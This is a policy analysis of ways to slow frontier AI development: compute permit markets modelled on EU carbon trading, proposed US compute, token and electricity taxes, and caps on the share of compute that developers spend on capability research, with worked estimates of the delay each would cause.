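The proposal offers countries without frontier labs money and some influence. Revenue from permit auctions would pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety work in those countries, and coalitions of countries could recognise one another's audits. Christoph sees this as a way for emerging economies to avoid both ungoverned dependence on foreign AI and an expensive attempt at self-sufficiency. But the best-resourced developers are all American, so the United States would presumably have to agree to share the revenue, and Christoph doesn't explain why it would.

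### A permit market designed for efficiency

*AI Cap-and-Trade* instead aims to reduce the energy that AI uses and to help academics and small companies compete, partly by letting efficient companies sell their spare permits. It proposes capping only inference, on the grounds that a cap on development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

In the paper's model, a company chooses how many operations to use, x. More operations reduce its models' errors, which are proportional to x^(−k), but each operation costs a. The company maximizes

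u = −x^(−k) − ax

and its best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If permits trade at a price b, every operation costs a + b, because a company that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it. The best choice is then x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. With k = 1 and both a and b equal to 0.01, use falls from 10 units to 7.1.

The paper's other main result is that a company can end up better off if it receives enough free permits. If the company in this example gets 10, it sells 2.9 of them and u rises from −0.200 to −0.183.

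This result depends on an assumed permit price. If every company were like this one and received 10 permits, they would all want to sell, so the price would fall to zero and they would all go back to using 10 units. To keep the price at 0.01, the regulator could issue only 7.1 permits per company, and u would then be −0.212, worse than with no scheme.

The rule for handing out permits is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a slowdown, because a company gets more free permits as it uses more compute. Its free permits equal its compute use multiplied by a benchmark for energy per operation and by an adjustment factor. If the factor is 1, a company that matches the benchmark gets enough permits to cover each extra operation, so it can grow without buying any. The model doesn't capture this because it holds the company's allowance fixed. The rule still rewards companies for using less energy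 per operation, but it doesn't limit the total number of operations.

How the regulator measures use would greatly affect how strict the scheme is. The paper mentions the EU's practice of averaging output over two years. If a company's use would otherwise triple every year, its average over the previous two years would be only 22% of what it wanted to use in the current year. The scheme would then be very strict, though largely unintentionally.

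To slow frontier AI development, the permits would have to cover R&D compute instead of inference. A cap on inference alone might speed up research by freeing chips for it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes moving chips the other way, from capability research to serving customers. The regulator would also have to fix the total in advance and count operations instead of electricity, since more efficient chips could otherwise do more research with the same permits.

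*AI Cap-and-Trade* would let companies save unused permits for later years. A slowdown would have to restrict this, because a developer that saved half its permits for two years could do twice a normal year's research in the third.

The paper's main example of efficiency is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that responded to US restrictions on access to advanced chips with methods that matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. The paper presents this as a good form of growth, but it is also one more reason for designers of a toll to tighten the cap over time.

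### Too many permits in Europe

The EU opened its carbon market in 2005 with a trial phase that ran through 2007. Companies had to hand in permits to cover their verified emissions and could trade any surplus, according to the UK National Audit Office's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009). National governments decided how many permits each plant would get. The European Commission lacked accurate data on each country's emissions, according to the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund (2013).

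In spring 2006, several countries reported emissions for 2005 that were well below expectations, suggesting there might be far too many permits. IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006) records a fall in the permit price from €30 a tonne on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May. The French research institute Ifri describes a long slide afterwards to below €1 by early 2007 and then below 20 cents. Companies could not carry these permits over into the next phase, so the spare ones were almost worthless.

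Permits from the second phase did not expire in this way, so the surplus piled up. The financial crisis reduced industrial output, and by January 2013 there were 2.1 billion spare permits, according to Environmental Defense Fund (2015). That was enough to cover more than a year of emissions from the plants in the scheme, which emitted about 1.8 billion tonnes in 2014.

The EU then replaced the national caps with a single one and made auctions the main way of distributing permits. The think tank Agora Energiewende puts the auctioned share at 57%. In 2019 a "market stability reserve" began withholding permits from auction when too many were in circulation and releasing them when they were scarce. The EU has removed more than 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026).

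Christoph points out that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by about 47%. The market does not explain the whole fall. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia, reports that emissions elsewhere in the economy fell by about 20% between 2005 and 2025. It also cites a study which found that the market reduced covered emissions by 11.5% between 2008 and 2016. The market had this effect even though permits were cheap at the time.

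Errors in setting the cap would grow much faster in a compute market than in a carbon market. Suppose a regulator expected research compute to grow fourfold a year and set the cap to match, but it grew only threefold. The cap would be a third too high after one year and 78% too high after two. Permits would be worth nothing, and the scheme would cause no delay. The EU took 14 years to get a working reserve for surplus carbon permits, but an AI permit market would need one from the start.

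A permit system would also need reliable data before the regulator issued any permits. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research require companies to report how they use their compute and independent auditors to check the reports. A year of such reports would probably have prevented much of Europe's first mistake.

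Free permits have also proved hard to withdraw. They helped to get the European scheme adopted, but companies were still defending them 21 years later. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) describes a July proposal to let companies keep free permits for longer. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported on a leaked compromise that included concessions on free permits. AI developers would probably fight just as hard to keep theirs.

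### When the same compute does more harm

felipecalerof considers cap-and-trade for AI and finds it less attractive than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever a company emits it, so trading permits can't increase the damage. But an operation used for frontier research is more dangerous than one used by, say, a small start-up. If the start-up sells its permits to a frontier developer, total compute stays the same and the danger rises.

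This can happen even between two frontier developers. If each of the leader's chips in the earlier example adds twice as much danger as each of the follower's, moving 150,000 chips' worth of permits to the leader raises the total danger by 11%.

Separate permits for R&D compute would solve part of the problem, because a company that runs a customer-service chatbot could not sell its unused compute allowance to a research lab. But developers would have a reason to label research as something else. Dean and Larsen think that strict auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that meant 6% of all a developer's chips, a developer permitted to use 20% of its chips for research could use 26%, which is 30% more than allowed. At threefold annual growth, that would shorten the delay from the permits by nearly three months.

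Separate permits would not stop the follower from selling to the leader. The regulator could instead require the leader to hand in two permits for every chip-hour, and give it twice as many permits at the start so that it could still run 450,000 chips. Trade would then leave the leader with 500,000 chips and the follower with 350,000. The leader's delay would be 5.1 months instead of 3.1, and the total danger would be the same as before the trade. But nobody knows whether the leader should hand in two permits per chip-hour or ten, and the regulator would have to change the requirement whenever another company took the lead.

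A simpler fix is to limit how many permits any one developer can use. With a limit of 500,000 chips, the leader would again be delayed by 5.1 months, and the follower would keep 400,000. The regulator would not need to estimate how dangerous each company's research was, and the two developers would still get more than half of the financial gain from unrestricted trade. This brings back a company cap much like the one in felipecalerof's design. If most frontier developers were already at the limit, they would have little to trade.

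## American proposals for a general compute tax

American politicians spent much of 2026 arguing about how to tax AI, but hardly any of their proposals single out frontier research. The rest would tax computing power regardless of its use, the tokens that AI companies sell, or the electricity that data centres consume. A tax on all compute could still slow frontier research if the rate were high enough, so its effect on that research depends largely on what its supporters want the tax to do.

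The Nobel laureate economist Simon Johnson has come closest to asking for a toll. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, quotes him calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation. But automation depends on how widely firms use AI, and a country could slow adoption while its labs kept training better models.

Other supporters mainly want the money. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so the government would lose income if AI replaced many workers. The former presidential candidate Andrew Yang wants a tax on computing power, and the Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* lists him among those who have imagined using one to pay for a universal basic income.

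Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood reviewed the options for the Brookings Institution in January 2026, and people on both sides of the argument cite their review. They oppose taxing computation or the equipment behind it under present conditions, comparing such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They are more open to a tax on the AI services that consumers buy. They would consider taxing AI capital itself only if AI systems did most of the producing and much of the consuming in the economy.

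### How near each tax comes to frontier training

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group, lists options for taxing AI. None of its 34 headings is a tax on training or research compute. Ten are charges on data centres and two are on chips or computer equipment. These twelve would raise the price of compute for every use, including research. Three are taxes on data. Ten fall on AI companies and their products, such as tokens and robotaxis. The other nine fall on employers who automate, or on businesses and investors generally, and would affect frontier research only by reducing demand for AI or the money available to build it.

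The main proposals in Congress appear below, with those that come closest to frontier training at the top.

| Sponsor | What the proposal charges | Use of the money | Effect on frontier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Data centres' receipts, at a low single-digit rate | Mainly displaced workers | Raises its cost slightly, even on a company's own chips |
| Warren, Salinas | Data centres' electricity | Health care, education and jobs (Warren); land, housing and clean-up (Salinas) | Raises its cost by under 1% at Salinas's rate |
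| Casar | Sales of tokens or AI services, and open models used to cut workforce costs | Public jobs | Misses it |
| Sanders | Half of each large AI company's stock, once | A public wealth fund | Costs the same however much research a company does |
| Kelly | Contributions from technology firms | Workers, infrastructure and the environment | Depends on the formula for contributions |

Senator Ron Wyden's plan comes closest to a general compute tax. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) describes a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators. Like a tax on cloud purchases, an ordinary receipts tax would miss a company that trains models in its own data centre. The staff therefore propose taxing "deemed" receipts, calculated from the cost of running the data centre plus a profit margin. This rule might apply to any operator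 with over $25 billion of data-centre assets, and to any data centre that does more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. These thresholds would cover the leading developers whether they rent their chips or own them.

The rate is far too low for a toll, and the staff say the tax will not stop data centres from being built. If the rate were 3% and compute would otherwise triple every year, the delay would be about ten days by the delay formula.

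Wyden's draft, released in October with the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), would also end several tax breaks for data centres, including the immediate write-off of new equipment and the research tax credit. Ending a subsidy raises the price of compute, as a tax does, and the idea has some support on the right. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute would start by removing all the industry's subsidies but opposes blocking data centres. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, warns that ending the write-off could push investment abroad.

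Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would take 50% of the stock of large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Thomson Reuters, it covers companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI businesses, and its definition of AI services refers to the computing power used to train a model. Training compute therefore helps determine which companies owe the tax, but the bill would work badly as a toll because a company that doubled its research would owe no more for doing so. The tax might still slow research by making investors less willing to buy shares.

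Senator Mark Kelly's plan is less specific. Faivre and Cen describe an "AI Horizon Fund" that technology firms would pay into.

### Why a token tax could favour research

Representative Greg Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, first suggested a tax that would count both tokens and the computing power used to train and run models, so that companies could not escape it by manipulating token counts. But the bill Casar introduced in August leaves out training compute. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a company would pay on the value of the tokens it sells or on its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. A company that deploys an open-weight model, one anybody can download, would itself owe the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs.

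*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the starting rates as 2% for tokens and 3% for revenue while unemployment is at or below 5%. The rates rise with unemployment. This makes sense for a jobs programme but not for a toll, since an ordinary recession would raise the rates and a dangerous advance that eliminated no jobs would not.

A tax on sales can favour research because a developer has to divide its chips between customers and research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1 million chips under contract and each chip-hour spent serving customers brings in $5. The first chip-hour of research is worth $10 to the company, and the value of an extra chip-hour falls by $1 for every 100,000 chips already doing research. The company puts 500,000 chips on research, because at that point an extra chip-hour is worth $5 in either use.

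A 3% tax on sales would reduce what the company keeps from customers to $4.85 per chip-hour, so it would move 15,000 chips from serving customers to research. A 20% tax would move 100,000. A charge of 50 cents on every chip-hour, whatever its use, would not change the split. A charge of $1 per chip-hour on research alone would move 100,000 chips from research to serving customers.

The shift towards research would be smaller if the company passed the tax on to its customers and they kept buying. Over a few years, lower profits could also leave the company with less money for chips of any kind. This would affect developers that fund research with investors' money less than those that depend on sales.

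Agents that do research inside a company generate many tokens, but the company doesn't sell those tokens, so a tax on sales would not cover them.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose adding a percentage tax to the price of tokens at the point of sale. Only final consumers would pay it. A chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt, because the aim is to replace lost tax revenue without burdening AI development or discouraging investment in it.

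Collecting the tax would be hard. A company could under-report its tokens by splitting text into fewer tokens or by hiding those a model produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the counts against their own records. If that failed, the taxed company would pay a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model. They concede that the two easier checks are unsolved research problems. Firms that run open models on their own chips would be even harder to audit.

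Irwin and colleagues also compare their token tax with a tax on FLOP. If a developer learns to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, its FLOP tax halves but its token tax stays the same, as does the amount of human work the tokens replace. This is a good reason to tax tokens if the purpose is to make up for lost wages. It hardly matters if the purpose is to slow research, because what a developer sells is a poor measure of what it is training. They accept that governments could combine the two taxes.

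### Virginia's tax on electricity

Virginia's tax on data centres' electricity use is the only new tax in this debate that a legislature has passed. Faivre and Cen think it is the first American tax tied directly to that use. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it as part of the state budget on 30 June 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

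The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity from 1 July 2026 until 1 July 2028. The rate is the same for storing photographs as for training a frontier model, and it applies whether operators buy their electricity or generate it themselves. The company responsible for the electricity account owes the tax, which the utility lists as a separate line on its bill. The state scheduled the first collection for September.

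Andrews (2026) reports in *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax* that the tax is expected to raise $1.2 billion over two years. The state can keep at most $600 million a year and refunds any excess to the operators in proportion to what they paid.

At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, data centres reach the $600 million limit when they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours in a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. If they used twice that, the refunds would cut the real rate to about 0.55 cents. The charge per unit therefore falls as the industry grows past that limit, whereas for a toll it has to rise.

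The tax is also very small compared with the price of compute. If an H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the tax adds about 1.5 cents to a chip-hour that costs $2. With compute tripling every year, a price increase of that size everywhere would delay development by about two and a half days. A six-month delay would need a tax of around $1.04 per kilowatt-hour, 95 times Virginia's rate. Even that tax would have less effect over time, because new chips would do more work with the same electricity.

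Virginia still gives data centres more in tax breaks than it collects from them through this tax. Data centres kept their state sales tax exemption, which Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) values at nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the industry had long defended its incentives by threatening to move to other states. Democrats in the state senate judged that the threat had weakened because other states were considering their own restrictions.

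The federal proposals are similar in scale. In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) calls for a "reasonable" excise tax (a tax on a particular good or activity) on the energy that data centres use, but she gives no rate. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (Office of Rep. Andrea Salinas, 2026) would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with a capacity above 1 megawatt. Leddy reports that Salinas estimates this would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours.

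### The economists' case against taxing compute

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht (2026) relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees that a government that needs money should tax final consumption rather than the inputs to production. Suppose a firm can do a job with $100 of compute or $120 of older methods. A 30% tax raises the cost of compute to $130, so the firm uses the older methods. The economy spends $20 more than it had to, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished product would have raised money without affecting the firm's choice of method.

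Compute is an input to many things, including drug discovery, fraud detection and weather forecasting, and a tax on it would raise costs along each supply chain. Data centres are also a form of capital. Albrecht argues that if investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax on capital reduces wages by leaving workers with less equipment, so workers would bear the cost of a tax meant to help them.

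Albrecht also raises the possibility of a subsidy, since chipmakers learn from experience and AI users make discoveries that benefit others. But Albrecht doesn't push for one, and distrusts arguments from spillovers whether they favor a tax or a subsidy.

These are strong arguments against using a compute tax to raise revenue, but they don't settle whether to have a toll, which is meant to make firms use less compute. The Diamond–Mirrlees result is about raising money with as little waste as possible, and its standard form assumes that production doesn't harm outsiders. The Pigouvian case for a toll rests on the assumption that frontier research does. Albrecht accepts that the tax would slow automation and allows that it might be sensible for someone who simply wants less AI.

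But the objection does count heavily against taxing *all* compute to slow frontier development. A hospital would pay the same rate to run imaging software as a developer would for a frontier training run, even though the software doesn't add the same danger. Albrecht notes that the waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate. By that rule, the 73% tax needed for a six-month delay would waste about 53 times as much as a 10% tax, most of it outside frontier research. A toll limited to frontier developers' research compute would avoid much of this loss.

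But a narrower tax is harder to define. Albrecht asks whether a chip that renders a video game would count, and expects firms to relabel their compute if the definition is narrow. Every exemption would also attract lobbyists. These problems are at least as bad for a tax on research compute.

### Lost adoption and relocation

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), puts more weight on growth. Forecasters expect American labour productivity to grow by only 1.4% a year until 2035, compared with over 3% in many years of the 1960s. ITIF expects AI to close part of that gap, and thinks a compute tax would do most harm to small firms that have not yet adopted AI. The Reason Foundation adds that governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, but that reducing AI use across the economy would also mean fewer medical advances and engineering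 solutions.

ITIF doubts that there is much of a problem to solve. It estimates that labour's share of national income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year for tax revenue to decline, whereas the share has fallen by about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years. It also estimates that no more than 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. These figures are relevant to taxes meant to protect workers or the budget, but much less relevant to catastrophic risk, which could be serious even if nobody lost a job.

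Casar responds to concerns about adoption by arguing that slower use of AI by large companies is "a feature as much as a bug", because it delays layoffs and gives workers time to adapt. Supporters of a frontier toll can't use this argument as easily, because many of them would be happy for hospitals and small firms to use existing models as much as they like, and a general compute tax slows that too.

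ITIF's other main objection is that data centres would move abroad. It names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies are already building or might build. If all the taxed work moved, the tax would not delay any of it. But moving has its own costs, so a company would pay a small tax rather than move.

Some of these taxes are much easier to avoid by relocating than others. A company can't avoid a tax on tokens sold to Americans by moving its chips to Brazil, because the customer is still in the United States. Training is easier to move, since it doesn't need to be near customers. The token tax is therefore the hardest to avoid, but it doesn't cover frontier research. Wyden's staff leave open how to treat foreign data centres, but suggest that non-tax barriers and America's lead in infrastructure may keep some companies in the country.

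### Can one tax raise money and slow AI?

In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that the aims of raising revenue and slowing AI down conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. They note that revenue from a tax on training compute would also shrink as training became more efficient.

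How soon the conflict appears depends on how buyers respond to the price. Suppose they spend $100 billion a year on compute before any tax. If they keep their total budget fixed, doubling the price halves the amount they use. In a second case, they are more sensitive to price, and doubling it cuts their use to a quarter.

| Tax rate | Use, fixed budget | Revenue, fixed budget | Use, sensitive buyers | Revenue, sensitive buyers |
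|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | $9 billion | 83% | $8 billion |
| 100% | 50% | $50 billion | 25% | $25 billion |
| 300% | 25% | $75 billion | 6% | $19 billion |

If buyers have a fixed budget, a higher tax rate always raises more money and slows AI more. If buyers are sensitive to price, revenue starts to fall once the rate passes 100%, but by then the tax has set compute back by about 15 months. Gordon and Patel are right that raising money and slowing AI eventually conflict if buyers are sensitive enough, but a tax could cause a long delay and raise a lot of money before that point.

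The political conflict may come sooner. A government that paid for child care or public jobs with an AI tax would lose part of that money if AI companies cut back, so it would have a reason to want them to grow. A toll's revenue is safer if it is spent on one-off uses or put in a fund that doesn't have to pay out a fixed amount every year.

Gordon and Patel also think that AI taxes would raise too little to repair the federal budget. They cite economists who modelled several futures with AI. Even in the best one, federal debt is about 126% of GDP in three decades, compared with 101% now. They would rather tax capital income more heavily, because much of the gain from AI is likely to go to owners of capital. They count it as an advantage that a tax on windfall profits would not affect AI use, though a supporter of tolls would disagree.

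### Passing a tax with a simple majority

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, the tactic of prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax can avoid this requirement through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass major tax and spending bills by simple majority. They see this as an important advantage of taxes over other ways of regulating AI. Both houses must first adopt a budget resolution that instructs their committees to write the bill, and the president can still veto the bill.

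The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, limits what a reconciliation bill may contain. A senator can object to any provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, usually on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The rule also excludes provisions that would increase deficits after the years the budget covers. In 2017, Congress used reconciliation to cut the tax penalty for having no health insurance to zero, but left the legal requirement to have insurance in place.

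A compute tax that raised billions of dollars would probably satisfy the rule, even with a progressive rate. A hard cap on research compute or a limit on the size of training runs almost certainly would not. Reporting requirements might survive if the government needed them to collect the tax. A rate so high that nobody would pay it is a doubtful case, since opponents could argue that its revenue was incidental to stopping the research. Sponsors of a toll should therefore choose a rate that raises substantial revenue. Even then, a later majority could repeal the toll by the same process.

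Even a simple majority may be hard to find. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) quotes the Republican senator Mike Rounds, who fears a tax would slow American AI and send it elsewhere. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". The public seems more willing. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies.

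Making data centres cover the costs of their power supply is easier to agree on than a general compute tax. Edwards (2026) reports in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* that in November the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill that would make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. Its sponsors estimate that data centres would contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under present policy. These payments would be a charge for a service, and the bill's supporters want to protect household electricity bills.

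### What AI companies have said about these taxes

Anthropic has been the most open to new taxes. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) offers several policy ideas that "merit further study". According to a summary by Eastgate Software, these include taxes on compute or token generation if AI causes moderate disruption. AiNews' *Anthropic Shares Policy Ideas to Prepare for AI-Driven Economic Shifts* notes that the company did not present the ideas as official positions.

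The company went further in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended responses to job losses that it was "willing to help fund". But Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes a three-stage plan with new kinds of tax only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. If both summaries are accurate, Anthropic now sets a higher threshold for a new tax than it did in 2025.

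Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more specific. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models and called it a reasonable solution, though against his own economic interest. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. The 3% rate is close to the starting rate of Casar's tax, and both taxes would leave research untaxed.

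OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 suggests higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the wealthy. It also proposes exploring "taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has agreed with Sanders that the public should own a stake in AI companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Osmonbekov asked whether it supports the taxes now before Congress.

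The Reason Foundation says Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who control xAI and Meta, have imagined a basic income funded by a compute tax. But in the post it quotes, Musk asks for federal cheques and doesn't mention a tax.

Both companies present their ideas as ways to share the gains from AI or to support people who lose work. Neither has offered, in these proposals, to pay more for doing more research. A toll also has to be in force while companies are still building their models, but a tax triggered by mass unemployment would start only after they had built the models that caused it.

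## Limits on the share of compute spent on capability research

A government can also collect a toll in kind, by requiring a developer to use a set share of its chips for something other than capability research, the work that makes models more capable. The developer keeps the chips and any revenue it earns from customers by using them, and gives up only the capability research it would have done on that share.

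A percentage limit lets a developer use more compute for capability research as its total compute grows, unlike a fixed cap on R&D compute. Under a 15% limit, a developer with 100 units of compute may use 15 for capability research. If it buys another 100 units, it may use 30.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed that frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The group is confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI can do all of a company's software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members disagree about whether the limits should start sooner.

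The simplest limit is an order that companies use all their compute to serve customers, which amounts to a pause. AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this order with almost no preparation, as a stopgap until it could enforce the 70% and 25% minimums. Under the order, engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and a company could generate training data in advance.

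Serving customers can also advance research, because a developer can train its next model on their conversations. Under the proposal, developers would therefore agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Auditors with the same access as senior employees would check that compute reported as external inference was actually used for it. The regulator would test each company's best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimums if progress was faster than it wanted.

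### Why the safety research has to be public

A company that must spend a quarter of its compute on safety has a reason to label some capability research as safety research. A regulator would struggle to challenge the label, because the company knows more about the work and much research serves both purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful.

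AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish what they do with this compute, an idea it credits to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Suppose a discovery costs a company $100 million in compute and gives it a lead worth $300 million. The company gains $200 million if it keeps the discovery secret. If it has to publish, its rivals get the discovery for free, so it loses its lead and is out $100 million. It would do better to use the compute for real safety research, and auditors would only need to check that it had published everything.

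Requiring publication removes the motive for disguising capability research, but if a safety project happens to find a way to make models more capable, every developer can use it. The rule could also make safety research less useful, since a company would be reluctant to run experiments on its production code if it had to reveal that code.

AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% for safety research, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most code from this research, but could withhold things like code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for more exceptions. If the rule produced safety research without much capability progress, the regulator would raise the minimum to 25%. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

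The group's second choice is to let companies keep the research private while auditors verify its purpose and estimate how much it helps capabilities. That would protect secrets, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

### The 15% cap and the one-year delay

The plan that Dean and Larsen published in November directly limits capability research. In their example, a developer starts with 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. After a reallocation, capability research takes 19% and serving customers takes 51%. The shares for safeguards against misuse and for research that doesn't advance capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%.

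They estimate that a somewhat stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by automated AI research, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan. They also think that a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more durable.

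The start date reflects how soon AI Futures Project expects automated research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI systems will probably become good enough at research in 2027 for a company to prefer them to the best human team. They revised their forecasts after METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

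Two simpler calculations suggest that a year is about right. Both start from the 66% of compute that advances capabilities in Dean and Larsen's example, which includes 2% that serves customers but also feeds training. Both assume that total compute grows fourfold a year. The first uses the simple delay formula for a tax, since it makes no difference to research speed whether a tax or a cap removes the compute. The second uses the square-root model of research speed that Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies to an 18-month takeoff (the period from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts). If a cap lowers capability research from 66% of compute to a share s, the takeoff lasts

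T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/m) months, where m = √(s/66%)

| Share left for capability research | Delay by the simple formula | Delay in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6.0 months | 4.1 months |
| 15% | 12.8 months | 9.3 months |
| 10% | 16.3 months | 12.1 months |
| 5% | 22.3 months | 17.2 months |

The last two rows show how much spillovers matter to the August proposal. In modelling it, AI Futures Project assumed that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. In effect, capability research would have 10% of compute rather than 5%, which shortens the delay by about five months in Gan's model.

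Limiting capability research to a constant share of compute also causes most of the delay early, while models are still fairly weak. AI Futures Project considers this a drawback of its own proposal, since extra time is worth more when models are more dangerous and can help with safety research. In Gan's model, a developer that cuts the share from 66% to 15% starts at 48% of its usual pace. By the end of the takeoff, it is back to 82% of the pace it would have had at the same level of capability without the cut, because it reaches that level later, when it has more chips.

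*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relates the growth rate of compute to AI progress, measured by the time horizon, the length of the tasks that models can complete. In two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, increasing training compute lengthened the time horizon by about the same proportion. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. As with a constant tax rate, a one-off cut in the research share would set progress back without slowing it afterwards. If total compute grew fourfold a year and the regulator wanted research compute only to double, the cap would have to fall from 15% to 7.5% after one year and to 3.75% after two.

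Another remedy is to add a deployment lag, a required wait before a new model may help build its successors. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect later.

Others would wait for a trigger. The think tank IFP would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what level. The government would push compute and talent towards serving customers, building applications or other goals only if developers passed that threshold. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a trigger based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model performance. GPT-6 Astra scores 169 on it, and AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms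 top experts at around 210. ptd accepts that 25% for safety at 205 is obviously not enough, but thinks companies might agree to it and that it would set a precedent. However, most of the time in which a slowdown could help might already have passed by the time a model scores 205.

### Verified compute disclosure

Each of these limits requires reliable records of how a company uses its chips, which developers don't seem to keep yet. Gan quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic describes planning its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, but that figure relied on best-effort labels.

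Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce proper accounts. It would start by logging every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, chip type, time and user. The entry for a research job would identify its code and data, any AI agent that started it, and any further jobs it started. When a model served a customer or an employee, the company would record which model it was, how many tokens it processed and whether the results would feed into training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it had agreed not to store the customer's data.

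The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If a newer chip counted as four H100s, 10,000 hours on it would count as 40,000 H100 hours.

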